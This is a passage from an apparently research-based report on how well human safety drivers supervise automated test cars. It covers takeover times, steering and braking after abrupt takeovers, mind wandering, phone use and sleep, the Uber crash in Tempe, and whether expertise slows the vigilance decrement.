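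One reason they aren't may be how researchers decide when a takeover is complete. Liang and colleagues count it as complete at the driver's first deliberate control input, usually when the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10% of its travel. Other researchers stop timing earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button. Liang and colleagues excluded those studies because getting ready to drive is largely a reflex, and the time it takes hardly changes from one situation to another.

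The phrase "assumed manual control" could cover either kind of end point. If some Californian companies recorded the moment the driver grabbed the wheel, their times would be short and much the same whatever was happening on the road. This might partly explain why Dixit and colleagues found such stable times across companies, but the reports are not detailed enough to check this.

Takeover time also depends on the "time budget" that experimenters set, which is the time between the request to take over and the point where the automation reaches its limit. People with a longer budget tend to take over more slowly but better. A driver with 15 seconds can look around first, while a test driver whose software has just crashed has to grab the wheel right away. A short takeover time may therefore reflect an emergency rather than skill, and it doesn't measure how well the driver then steered and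 braked.

Timing also starts at different points, because some of the times in the meta-analysis include noticing the problem. To find out whether professionals are faster, researchers would need to test safety drivers and consumer drivers in the same car with the same warnings, and time them to the same action.

The experiments do show the same long tail of slow takeovers as the California reports. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times typically cluster at the fast end, with a smaller number of very slow responses. They warn against designing a system around the mean, because many drivers need much longer. The same warning applies to employers who rely on the 0.85-second reaction time reported for test drivers.

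### Two more seconds at 40 mph

A car going 40 mph travels only about 15 metres in the 0.85 seconds a driver takes, on average, to react to an alarm. If the car gives no alarm and the driver needs two seconds to notice the failure and another 0.85 seconds to react, the car travels about 51 metres before the driver has control. The two seconds is an assumption, since nobody has measured how long safety drivers take to notice such failures on the road.

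In the stopped-van example, using the same braking rates as before, a car travelling at 40 mph needs about 67 metres to stop if it brakes gently and about 23 metres if it brakes hard. If the car doesn't start braking at 67 metres, and the driver brakes hard 0.85 seconds after noticing, the driver has to notice while the car is still at least about 38 metres from the van to stop in time.

| Time to notice | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop | Result |
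|---|---|---|---|
| None (an alarm sounds at once) | 15 m | 38 m | Stops 29 m short of the van |
| 1 second | 33 m | 56 m | Stops 11 m short |
| 2 seconds | 51 m | 74 m | Hits the van at about 22 mph |
| 3 seconds | 69 m | 92 m | Hits the van at 40 mph |

To stop the car in time, the driver must notice the failure within about 1.6 seconds. In this example the brakes reach full force immediately, so the limit in a real car would be a little shorter.

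All four drivers in the table have the same 0.85-second reaction time. A company that measured only this would rate them as equally good, although two of them have crashed. Halving their reaction time through better seating or more practice would save less than half a second. Helping them notice failures a second sooner would save more than twice as much.

The table also shows that a vigilance decrement would be dangerous if it lengthened the time a driver takes to notice a problem. An increase from one second to two would turn a safe stop into a crash. The California data don't show whether the time to notice grows over a shift.

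Drivers can shorten this time by anticipating a mistake, as the Oxfordshire drivers did at places where they knew the bus would brake harshly. But even a cautious takeover can leave too little time. Banerjee and colleagues describe a crash in Mountain View in which a Waymo prototype had decided to yield to a pedestrian but hadn't stopped. The test driver took control as a precaution and could do little except brake. A car changing lanes behind the prototype then hit it. The other driver was legally at fault, but Banerjee and colleagues attribute the crash mainly to how little time the test driver had left after detecting the problem. They expect that such accidents could become common as self-driving cars spread, because drivers have so little time to detect faults and react.

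### Takeovers under the 2026 rules

According to the California DMV, the rules it adopted in April 2026 require new monthly reports on takeovers after a system failure. These reports must give the date, time, location and cause, but the rules don't bring back the requirement to report how long the driver took.

This duty began on August 26, 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect. TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, a regulatory notice from the testing and certification company, gives the effective date as April 28. Companies must also report hard braking, but only when the automated system does it, so the figures would not include a driver who notices a stopped van late and brakes hard manually.

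The DMV can also request data about a system failure, including up to 30 seconds of sensor information from before the event. This may include camera footage and plots of the distance and speed difference between the car and whatever was in its path. An analyst could use such data to identify when the car should have started braking and measure the time from then until the driver acted. That time would include how long the driver took to notice the failure as well as to react to it.

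It still couldn't give a hit rate, but it would reveal late takeovers, including those that came without an alert. In a case like the Nissan that failed to detect the vehicle ahead, it would provide the missing starting point for timing the driver's takeover.

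## Steering and braking after an abrupt takeover

A driver can grab the wheel in under a second and still skid, drift out of the lane or swerve into someone else. In October 2018, a Waymo safety driver in California reacted quickly to one vehicle but hit another.

### The Mountain View motorcycle collision

Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), filed with the California DMV, describes a crash that followed a test driver's takeover. A Waymo minivan was driving itself along El Camino Real in Mountain View at about 21 mph on a clear, dry morning. A box truck was blocking two lanes, and a car on the minivan's left began to move into the minivan's lane to get round the truck. The test driver took manual control and started changing lanes to the right. A motorcyclist doing about 28 mph had just pulled out from behind the minivan to overtake it on the right,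 and the minivan's right rear corner hit the motorcycle. The motorcyclist reported injuries and went to hospital.

Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), a blog post by its chief executive, says that the driver, who had trained in defensive driving, reacted quickly to avoid what he thought would be a collision but did not see the motorcyclist.

The motorcycle was gaining on the minivan by about 3 metres a second. Two seconds before the crash, it was only about 6 metres further back and may still have been in the minivan's own lane. A driver who had checked the right-hand mirror a few seconds earlier could therefore have seen a clear lane. He needed to look again just before steering, and at 21 mph the minivan travels almost 5 metres during even a half-second glance.

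Waymo also claims in the post that its software would have avoided the collision. It says the system was tracking both vehicles and correctly predicted what they would do, and that in a simulation the minivan slowed down and moved slightly within its lane. Waymo ran that simulation itself and doesn't explain in the post what it assumed about the other two road users' reactions to a slowing minivan. The claim is plausible but much less certain than the collision and the injury. The sequence of events also comes from Waymo, although the company certified its DMV report under penalty of perjury. The two accounts differ on how urgent the takeover was. In the DMV report, the driver acted "out of an abundance of caution", while in the blog post he expected a crash.

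If the simulation is right, an unnecessary takeover injured someone. Drivers are usually advised to take over whenever in doubt, on the assumption that needless takeovers do little harm. That is probably true of most of them, but a driver can't see what the software is planning, so some takeovers will replace a safe manoeuvre with a worse one.

Waymo's report also lists the minivan as in conventional mode, because the driver had already switched off the automation. Anyone who counted only crashes in autonomous mode would miss a crash that began with a takeover.

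### Four ways to judge a takeover

Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers on takeovers from Level 3 automation. Most of the measures in those papers describe how far the car strays, how forcefully the driver uses the controls or how close the car comes to a collision. Only three papers timed how long drivers took to complete a lane change. The table also includes a more general measure, the time until control is stable.

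| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral drift | Distance from the lane centre, often given as the standard deviation of the car's position in the lane | A deliberate swerve around an obstacle also increases it |
| Peak steering and braking | The largest steering angle, pedal input or acceleration after the takeover | A real emergency may call for hard braking |
| Minimum time to collision | The gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, at its lowest point | It often covers only the obstacle ahead |
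| Time until control is stable | Time from the takeover until steering and lane position return to the driver's normal range | The result depends on what counts as normal |

A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stopped van 40 metres away has a time to collision of 2.9 seconds, assuming neither vehicle changes speed. If the driver brakes late and the car stops only after the time to collision has fallen to half a second, the takeover was a near miss, even if the driver responded quickly to the alert.

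The Mountain View driver might have scored well on this measure even though he hit the motorcycle. His lane change took him away from the car merging from the left, which would have increased his time to collision with that car.

Peak braking and peak steering also need to be considered together, because both use the tyres' limited grip. Suppose the tyres can provide a total acceleration of 8 m/s². Braking and steering forces act at right angles and combine by Pythagoras's theorem, so a driver braking at 7 m/s² has √(8² − 7²), or about 3.9 m/s², left for steering. A driver who swerves hard while still braking hard may exceed the tyres' grip and start to slide.

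Cao and colleagues found that researchers calculate drift, time to collision and steering corrections in different ways, which makes it hard to compare takeover quality between studies.

### Steering habits from a different speed

A car responds more sharply to the steering wheel at high speed than at low speed. A driver who last steered in slow traffic and takes over on a fast road may turn the wheel too far out of habit.

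Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, tested this on a track by altering the car's steering ratio, which is how many degrees the steering wheel must turn to turn the road wheels by one degree. Kubota (2016) describes the procedure in a Stanford news article. The 22 drivers steered for about 15 seconds, along a straight and through a lane change, and then let the car drive itself back to the start. After four runs, the researchers changed the ratio from 15:1 to 2:1 for ten runs, then restored it for six more. At 2:1, a 30-degree turn of the steering wheel moved the road wheels by 15 degrees instead of 2.

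The researchers warned the drivers about the change and let them try the new steering on the straight. All of the drivers completed the lane change, but they still wobbled, steering too much and then too little. When the original steering ratio came back, they had to adapt again and at first turned the wheel too little. The researchers' explanation is that drivers can know about a change and even plan for it, but still need practice to adjust their movements.

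Drivers did not need this period of adjustment when the researchers changed the steering torque, which is how heavy the wheel feels. *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties* (Russell, 2015), a doctoral dissertation that covers these experiments, concludes that people adapt their steering according to the angle of the wheel rather than the force needed to turn it.

The change in steering ratio was severe, making the car 7.5 times as sensitive. The steering angle needed to change lanes in a given time falls roughly with the square of the car's speed, and the square root of 7.5 is about 2.7, so the effect was like speeding up from 25 mph to 68 mph between one stint of manual driving and the next. In an ordinary takeover, the driver can see and feel how fast the car is going and has years of practice steering at that speed. The Stanford drivers had none of this help, so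 most takeovers should disrupt steering less than the experiment did.

A safety driver who moves to an unfamiliar test vehicle is more like the experiment's participants. Driving manually at different speeds before each period of supervision would let the driver get used to the steering before an emergency. A briefing on how the new vehicle steers wouldn't be enough, judging by how little the warning helped in the experiment.

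### Startle and the wrong pedal

A sudden alarm or hazard can startle drivers, making them tense up before they understand the problem. Their first movement may then be too large, and when they correct it, they may overcorrect and send the car towards the other side of the road.

The evidence that this happens after automated driving is indirect. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note in *Automation Aftereffects* that drivers in simulators have made more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after a period of automation, but that researchers don't know how far this applies to real roads. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers braked harder when they had less time or received a more urgent request. The drivers may have been startled, but braking harder is also sensible when time is short.

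In a simulator study at San José State University, all 40 participants received a sound and a visual warning when the automation failed. More than three-quarters of them accelerated and steered instead of braking, according to Mineta Transportation Institute's *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* (2019). When the researchers asked them afterwards, a third of this group, or about ten people, thought they had braked.

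Using the accelerator wasn't necessarily wrong, since a driver may need it to keep up speed once the automation has shut off. The false memories are more worrying for an employer that investigates incidents by asking the driver what happened. A driver can be honest and still name the wrong pedal, so the investigator needs the vehicle's recording.

Favaro's *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* mainly examined how speed, age and time spent in automated mode affected the takeover. It measured response times and how far the car drifted from the lane centre, including the total drift through an S-shaped curve compared with the same person's manual driving. Speed significantly affected every measure, and drivers did better at 55 mph than at 65 mph.

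By the rough rule used earlier, the same steering error moves a car about 40% further sideways in a given time at 65 mph than at 55 mph, because (65 ÷ 55)² is about 1.4. Some of the extra drift at the higher speed would therefore occur even if drivers reacted the same way at both speeds. The study supports testing new software at lower speeds first, when the driver's mistakes will also do less harm.

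Drivers aged 55 and over drifted least. The study divided 40 people among three age groups, so this is weak evidence that older drivers are better at taking over, but it gives employers no reason to exclude them.

### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

Drivers can prepare for a takeover by keeping their hands on the wheel, which removes one movement from the response and might keep them involved. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and four colleagues, 2018) reports the best test of this idea, three experiments on a Swedish test track.

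The participants were 106 Volvo employees. Each supervised a car that followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h for half an hour, with no other traffic. The vehicle ahead then swerved, revealing a stationary balloon car or a full garbage bag about three seconds away. The obstacle had been briefly visible on a bend several seconds earlier.

In the first experiment, the test car braked by itself. Only 6 of the 30 drivers steered to avoid the balloon car, one of them before the automatic braking began. In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle.

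The third experiment tested hand position. Thirty drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and received a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds. Nine of them crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who could place their hands wherever they liked. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the rule helped. Seven of the nine who crashed under the rule already had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before impact.

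Inattention doesn't explain the crashes well either. All 76 drivers received reminders when they looked away too long, and the drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle. Most of them had expected the car to deal with it. One participant said he had been about to steer around the bag but thought the car would do so.

All 60 drivers in the third experiment had also taken a half-hour class, where they learned that the car could not detect objects in the road and watched videos of what to do. Even so, 27% crashed. Victor and Tivesten suspect that half an hour of smooth driving led them to trust the car despite what they had learned. The Oxfordshire driver who watched his bus mount a kerb seems to have made the same kind of mistake.

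Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used videos of the same 76 drivers to time each one's first visible sign of surprise, first touch of the wheel, first steering movement and first use of the brake. Their analysis explains the earlier result in more detail but isn't an independent replication. Drivers required to keep their hands on the wheel began steering a median of 1.31 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.58 seconds for those without that rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

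Trust made a much clearer difference.

| | Low trust (26 drivers) | High trust (46 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise, median | 7.34 s before the obstacle | 7.57 s before |
| First steering movement, median | 1.91 s before | 1.10 s before |
| Crashes | 0 | 21 |

The two groups noticed something unusual at about the same time, but the trusting drivers waited another 0.8 seconds before steering. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so some who had crashed may have exaggerated their trust to explain why they did nothing. Such exaggeration can't account for the delay, which was measured from the video.

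The delay also meant that drivers could no longer avoid the obstacle by braking alone. At 70 km/h, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 27 metres to stop. A driver who acts 1.91 seconds before reaching the obstacle has 37 metres left and can still stop in the lane, but one who acts at 1.10 seconds has only 21 metres left and has to swerve.

Nearly all the drivers swerved, and only 6 of the 55 who avoided the obstacle braked at all. The researchers counted any drive without contact as a success, which was reasonable on a track with no other traffic. On El Camino Real, however, swerving put a motorcyclist in hospital. The 28% crash rate may understate how often these takeovers would have led to crashes in traffic, although drivers might swerve less readily when they know other vehicles are around.

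A hands-on rule may still be useful for other failures. Pipkorn and colleagues note that a driver holding the wheel might instinctively resist if the car suddenly steered the wrong way. They also cite an experiment in which drivers responded better to a drift out of the lane when the car required their hands on the wheel after they ignored attention reminders. The rule seems worth keeping for safety drivers as protection against steering faults, but following it shouldn't count as evidence that a driver is ready to act.

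Better warnings would help more. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza found in *It's about time!* that earlier takeover requests led to safer responses. But earlier requests only help with failures that the software detects.

### Recent studies and the missing professionals

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* that a shorter takeover time does not always mean a better takeover. A driver may take over quickly by braking abruptly, which is less comfortable and can force the vehicle behind to brake too. In their simulator experiment, 57 people each took over nine times, in light to heavier traffic and with memory tasks of varying difficulty. The takeover request came seven seconds before the car would reach a crash blocking the road, and drivers had to change lanes to get past.

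Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded faster, especially in reflexive actions. The quality of the manoeuvre depended more on "spare capacity", the difference between what a driver can handle and what the situation demands. This suggests that an employer could improve response times by keeping drivers alert but still see poor takeovers where traffic is too demanding. However, each takeover request came within a minute of the start of a drive, so the experiment did not test takeovers after an hour of supervision.

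Hazards also differ in what they require of a driver. In *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), people in a simulator had to take over when they met either a pedestrian or a stationary crash scene, sometimes while holding a conversation or doing a memory task. The type of hazard affected their driving more than the extra task did. Manoeuvres took longer and varied more when a pedestrian was involved. A longer manoeuvre isn't necessarily worse, because a pedestrian can change direction and a careful driver may wait to see what they do. A company that tests its recruits only with stationary obstacles wouldn't learn how they respond to pedestrians.

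These results may not apply to professional safety drivers. Liang and colleagues recruited licensed drivers through email, LinkedIn and flyers, and Azimi and colleagues were interested in drivers of semi-automated cars in general. Volvo's researchers excluded test drivers, which made sense for a study of ordinary drivers, but their results don't show whether people who are paid to expect errors would have braked for the garbage bag.

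Companies could use their own recordings to measure how test drivers steer and brake after an abrupt takeover. Waymo says its cars track the position, direction and speed of every object around them, which is enough to calculate drift, peak braking and time to collision for every takeover, including time to collision with traffic approaching from behind. A camera facing the driver would show whether they checked the next lane before steering into it.

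## Mind wandering, phone use and sleep

Safety drivers stop supervising the software when their minds wander, when they watch a phone, or when they fall asleep. A driver whose mind is wandering may still be looking at the road. These lapses need different remedies, because a phone ban doesn't prevent daydreaming and a well-rested driver can still watch television.

Favaro and colleagues note that drowsy drivers tend to look for something stimulating to do, so a driver may pick up a phone partly to stay awake. If an employer bans phones without making the work less dull, some drivers may become drowsy instead.

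### Measuring thoughts, glances and eyelids

Researchers usually measure mind wandering with "thought probes". In *Relationship between workload and mind-wandering in simulated driving*, for example, drivers hear a brief tone and then report whether their minds were wandering just before it. Researchers have to ask because people usually don't notice when their thoughts drift.

Another method is to have drivers press a button whenever they notice their mind wandering, but this misses the episodes they don't notice, which may be the most dangerous. *The Mind-Wandering Phenomenon While Driving* (Voinea, Gîrbacia and colleagues, 2025), a review of 64 studies, describes a simulator experiment in which 118 students strayed furthest from their lane when their minds had wandered without their realising it.

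Probes would be awkward to use on a test shift. Each tone brings the driver's attention back, so frequent probes would change the mind wandering they are supposed to measure. As with sleepiness surveys, drivers might also hide lapses from their employer.

A physical sign of mind wandering would avoid both problems, but researchers haven't found a dependable one. In *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving*, Baldwin, Roberts and colleagues (2017) had people drive the same monotonous motorway for 20 minutes at a time over five days. According to Voinea and colleagues, when the drivers' minds were wandering, their brains responded less to probe tones and their speed and lane position varied less. Smooth driving therefore doesn't prove that someone is paying attention, and it can't be used to judge the attention of a safety driver who isn't steering.

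Eye movements give mixed results. *Driven to Distraction* (2024) recorded 14 people during a simulated automated drive through New York. In one scene, the participant who was most focused overall checked a traffic light ten times, while the one whose mind wandered most checked it once. But both followed pedestrians with their eyes, so a camera system that measured only whether the gaze was moving could have classed both as attentive.

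Phone use is easier to measure than mind wandering. A reviewer watches video of the driver and records when each glance leaves the road, where it goes and how long it lasts. This "video coding" gives the share of time the driver spent looking away and the length of the longest glance away, but it can't show what the driver took in while looking ahead.

Researchers often measure sleepiness with PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids cover most of the pupil, typically at least 80% of it. A driver whose eyes are closed for 6 seconds in a minute has a PERCLOS of 10%. Those 6 seconds could be thirty closures of 0.2 seconds each or a single long one, during which a car at 45 mph would travel 120 metres. An employer therefore needs to know the longest closure as well as the percentage.

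### Mind wandering while the car drives

In *Vigilance decrement and passive fatigue caused by monotony*, Körber, Cingel and colleagues (2015) had 20 people supervise a partially automated car on a six-lane motorway in a simulator for 42.5 minutes. The participants responded to certain tones during the drive and answered a questionnaire about their thoughts at the start and end. By the end, they reported more mind wandering, and their blinks and pupils had changed in ways that suggested fatigue, but their reactions to the tones had not slowed significantly.

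This result suggests that a wandering mind doesn't always slow responses. But the signals were frequent, with one tone in five requiring a response, and easier to notice than a car drifting or braking late. Everyone also had the automation switched on, so the experiment can't show whether they would have daydreamed less while driving manually.

Voinea and colleagues summarise other experiments that fill some of these gaps. Hidalgo-Muñoz and colleagues (2019) found that people reported more mind wandering in automated simulated driving than in manual driving. In another 2019 experiment, 12 students supervised a partially automated car in a simulator, and mind wandering was associated with slower responses to warning tones. In Körber's experiment, responses to the tones did not slow over the drive, but both samples were small.

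When a driver does respond, the delay may be modest. In a 2021 simulator experiment, 60 participants took 150 to 300 milliseconds longer to brake in the drives where they reported the least attention. At 40 mph, a car covers about 3 to 5 metres in that time, which could turn a near miss into a collision.

In an experiment by Amre and Steelman (2023), 80 people watched a 15-minute video of a motorway as if they were supervising a partially automated car. Partway through, the researchers reversed the roadside scenery and signs, as in a mirror. Of those who reported mind wandering, 21% noticed the change, compared with 50% of those who didn't. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how seriously they took the task, so mind wandering may not explain the whole gap. Reversed signs are also less urgent than a hazard such as a stopped van.

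Amre and Steelman told half the participants to keep their hands on a steering wheel and the other half to keep their eyes on the road. The hands-on group reported less mind wandering. A hands-on rule didn't reduce crashes on Volvo's test track, but the main problem there was trust in the car rather than inattention. Holding the wheel might help keep drivers' thoughts on the road without reducing their trust in the car.

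Mind wandering doesn't always make people miss things. In a 2022 study by Mueller and colleagues, people drove for an hour on real roads, and an oversized pink teddy bear overtook them three times. Those who remembered the bear better reported more mind wandering but also looked around more widely, perhaps because they had attention to spare for both.

Drivers seem to concentrate when they expect to need to. Burdett and colleagues (2019) asked 25 people about their thoughts at 15 points on a familiar urban route, which they drove manually. Everyone reported some mind wandering, mostly on slow, quiet and simple stretches. They reported the least at roundabouts, where the crash rate was highest. This habit is sensible in an ordinary car but riskier for a safety driver, because software can fail on a straight, quiet road that a human would find easy.

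Supervisors may also misjudge how ready they are. In a Macquarie University study, people using automation recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually, and overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond (reported in Downes, 2025, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*).

Researchers have not yet shown how much mind wandering harms takeovers by professionals. *Mental States and Machine* (Lo, Chu and colleagues, 2025) compared takeovers in seven mental states, including mind wandering, distraction, fatigue and anger. The pilot study had only six students, split between two kinds of warning, so it could not establish the size of the effect even for students.

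### The Uber test driver in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), contains the most detailed public record of how one safety driver behaved before a crash.

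The driver had worked for Uber since June 2017, completed a three-week training course and supervised the car on this route 73 times. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The award was for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which could be judged without measuring whether she watched the road.

Before the drive, a camera inside the car recorded her placing a mobile phone at the bottom of the centre console. The car was moving for 31.5 minutes on public roads before the crash, and she spent 34% of that time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash, on an earlier lap along the same stretch of road.

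In the nearly three minutes before the impact, she looked down 23 times, about once every 8 seconds. Seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. The table shows the last 6 seconds.

| Time before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Approaches at about 45 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but doesn't recognise her as one | Still looking down |
| 3.9 s | Comes out of a bend onto a straight section | Still looking down |
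| About 2 s | Could still stop if the driver braked fully, by the NTSB's estimate | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an imminent collision but suppresses braking for a second | Still looking down |
| About 1 s | Continues towards the pedestrian | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Reaches the pedestrian at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

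The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, though the time may have been slightly longer. At the speed and braking force in the report, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, which it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. Noticing the danger took no expertise, because the street lights lit the pedestrian's path and nothing blocked the driver's view of her.

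The driver told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's test tablet. The tablet's log shows that she hadn't touched it for about 19 minutes. A streaming service's records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the drive. The phone was out of the camera's view, so the NTSB used these records and the direction of her gaze to conclude that the phone had distracted her.

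The tablet's log also recorded a takeover about 19 minutes before the crash, during the period covered by the streaming records. The software warned the driver that it was switching off, and she took control 3 seconds later. Her response was slower than the average in California's reports, but not alarmingly so, and it did not show how often she looked away.

The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor, so a sleepiness survey or an eyelid camera would probably have found nothing wrong. It called the driver's prolonged distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. This explanation can be true even if she also broke a rule that, in some people's view, most professionals would never break. She chose to look away, but each glance away that passed without incident, including the one of 26.5 seconds, would have made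 the next one seem safer.

### How little Uber checked

Uber could have discovered this behaviour from the car's inward-facing camera, which had recorded the drive. Managers were supposed to check such videos at random for rule violations, but Uber told the NTSB that they did so infrequently, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber couldn't document how many checks it had done. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos before the crash.

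Uber already knew that some of its drivers used phones. Through video reviews between April 2017 and February 2018, it had found 18 who broke its phone policy. Using a phone while operating a vehicle was supposed to lead to dismissal, but Uber dismissed only nine of them and retrained the other nine.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars. Until then, the driver had watched the road while a colleague in the passenger seat recorded events on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to the driver so that it could run more cars. The driver then sometimes had to look away from the road to use a tablet, and nobody was in the next seat to notice if the driver used a phone.

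A useful check could have been quick. The driver looked down 34% of the time, so a reviewer looking at ten random still images from the drive would have had a 98% chance (1 − 0.66^10) of seeing her look down at least once, and would have seen it three or four times on average. Drivers have legitimate reasons to look at a tablet, so one downward glance proves little, but three or four in ten images would have justified watching the whole recording.

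After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB's account doesn't show how much this reduced distraction.

### Falling asleep at the wheel

When Google let employees who were not professional test drivers try an early motorway system in 2012 and 2013, cameras recorded extensive use of personal devices, brief "microsleeps" and some people asleep for extended periods. This happened even though the employees had two hours of training, knew that Google was monitoring them and were supposed to watch the system continuously. Favaro and colleagues report incautious behaviour in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11% of those shorter than 15. Longer sessions leave more time for a lapse, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.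 If short sessions averaged 10 minutes and the risk per minute never changed, a session would have to last about an hour and a half for the chance of incautious behaviour to reach 66%.

The Association for Psychological Science's *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a simulator experiment in which trained observers rated participants' fatigue. Even well-rested participants reached medium to high levels within 35 minutes of automated driving, and those who had slept five hours or less tired sooner. Looking tired isn't the same as falling asleep, but a safety driver's normal stint is well over 35 minutes.

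A rider's video from November 2025 appears to show a driver asleep while supervising one of Tesla's ride-hailing cars in the San Francisco area. Looking down at a phone also lowers the eyelids, though, and a passenger may find it hard to tell from sleep. Footage from a driver-facing camera and the car's log could show how long the driver's eyes were closed and whether the car gave any alert. If the driver was asleep, having a paying passenger aboard didn't prevent it.

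### Why incidents don't give a rate

The Tempe crash shows that a trained, paid safety driver can stop watching the road for long periods, but a single case doesn't show how common this is.

Calculating a rate of phone use requires a known number of drivers or hours, chosen regardless of whether anything went wrong. Uber's count of 18 drivers who used phones doesn't come from such a sample, because Uber mostly looked at videos after a complaint. Dividing 18 by the 254 drivers employed at its Tempe centre at the time of the crash gives 7%, but Uber also tested in four other places. The true share could have been much higher, because most drivers may never have had a video reviewed. Passengers' videos can't provide a rate either, since people rarely post a recording of a driver who is paying attention.

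Crash records are also a poor measure of inattention, because most lapses never lead to a crash. Uber counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, so they provide little evidence of where the test driver was looking.

Figures also depend on what researchers count. A driver who spends one minute of every four-hour shift on the phone uses it in 100% of shifts but only 0.4% of the time. Google's 66% is a share of sessions, Uber's 18 is a number of people, and the 34% in Tempe is a share of one person's driving time, so they can't be compared or combined.

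Mind wandering is even harder to count. Voinea and colleagues describe a French study in which researchers interviewed 955 injured drivers in hospital. Highly distracting thoughts just before the crash were more common among drivers responsible for it (17%) than among the others (9%). By contrast, a US analysis of recorded driving identified mind wandering alone as a factor in fewer than 1% of severe crashes. Part of the difference may be that interviewers can ask about thoughts, while people who review recordings have to infer them. Injured drivers may also misremember or look for an excuse.

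A company could estimate how often its drivers use phones or fall asleep by reviewing randomly chosen hours of video from all of them. If reviewers checked 300 hours and found no phone use, the company could be 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than about 1% of hours. If they found it in 30 of those hours, the estimate would be 10%. The reviewers would have to catch every instance, and the sample would have to cover many drivers, because 300 hours of one careful driver would show very little about the others.

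## Does expertise protect professional monitors?

Experience might make a person better at recognising hazards, raise the share they catch at the start of a watch, or slow the decline as the watch goes on. Only a slower decline counts as protection from the vigilance decrement. An employer therefore can't assume that experienced safety drivers stay attentive for longer just because they catch more errors than new ones.

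### Starting level and rate of decline

Recognising a hazard can take skill as well as alertness. Many objects look very different in an X-ray image than in reality, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, so airport screeners need initial and recurrent training to detect threats well. A screener who doesn't know what a dangerous object looks like on the screen will miss it even when fully alert. A safety driver who doesn't know how late the car usually brakes can miss a hazard for a similar reason.

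Better recognition should raise the starting level, but it needn't slow the decline. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Errors caught at the start | Errors caught after an hour | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Expert who declines as fast as the novice | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Expert who barely declines | 90% | 88% | 2 points |

Both experts perform better than the novice throughout. A company that tested the two experts only at the start of a shift would rate them as equals, but after an hour one misses 25 of every 100 errors and the other misses 12.

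Hit rates can also make an expert's decline look smaller than it is. Suppose a novice and an expert both lose half a unit of sensitivity (d′) while their false alarm rates stay the same. The novice's hit rate falls from 60% to 40%, but the expert's falls only from 90% to 78%. The expert's drop is smaller because the bell curve is thinner toward its tail, not because expertise protected them. To rule this out, researchers have to count false alarms as well as hits.

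### Lifeguards and camera operators

In *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour*, Sharpe and Smith (2024) tested 108 working lifeguards, who each watched a simulated pool for an hour. Thirty-two computer-controlled swimmers moved around at random, and every five minutes one sank over 30 seconds. The lifeguards pressed a clicker whenever they noticed one of the 11 drownings.

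| Group | Number | Average time in the job | When detection fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 20 | 15 years | Significantly lower by the seventh drowning, at 35 minutes |
| Intermediate | 47 | 3.5 years | Significantly lower by the second drowning, at 10 minutes |
| Novice | 41 | 5 months | None detected from the sixth drowning, at 30 minutes, onwards |

Over the hour, the experienced lifeguards' detection rate was about 27 percentage points higher than the intermediate group's and 44 points higher than the novices'. Sharpe and Smith didn't find a significant decline when they compared the novices' results from one drowning to another, but the novices' detection rate started at only 27% and ended at zero, so it had little room to fall. The difference between the experienced and intermediate groups is better evidence that experience delays the decline.

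The experienced group's decline may have started before 35 minutes, though. Each drowning gave one hit or miss per lifeguard, so with only 20 people, one or two extra misses would not have been statistically significant. The experienced lifeguards were already looking around less by 25 minutes, as measured by how often their gaze settled on something. Sharpe and Smith also didn't record false alarms, so they can't say how much of the experienced group's advantage came from being more willing to call something a drowning.

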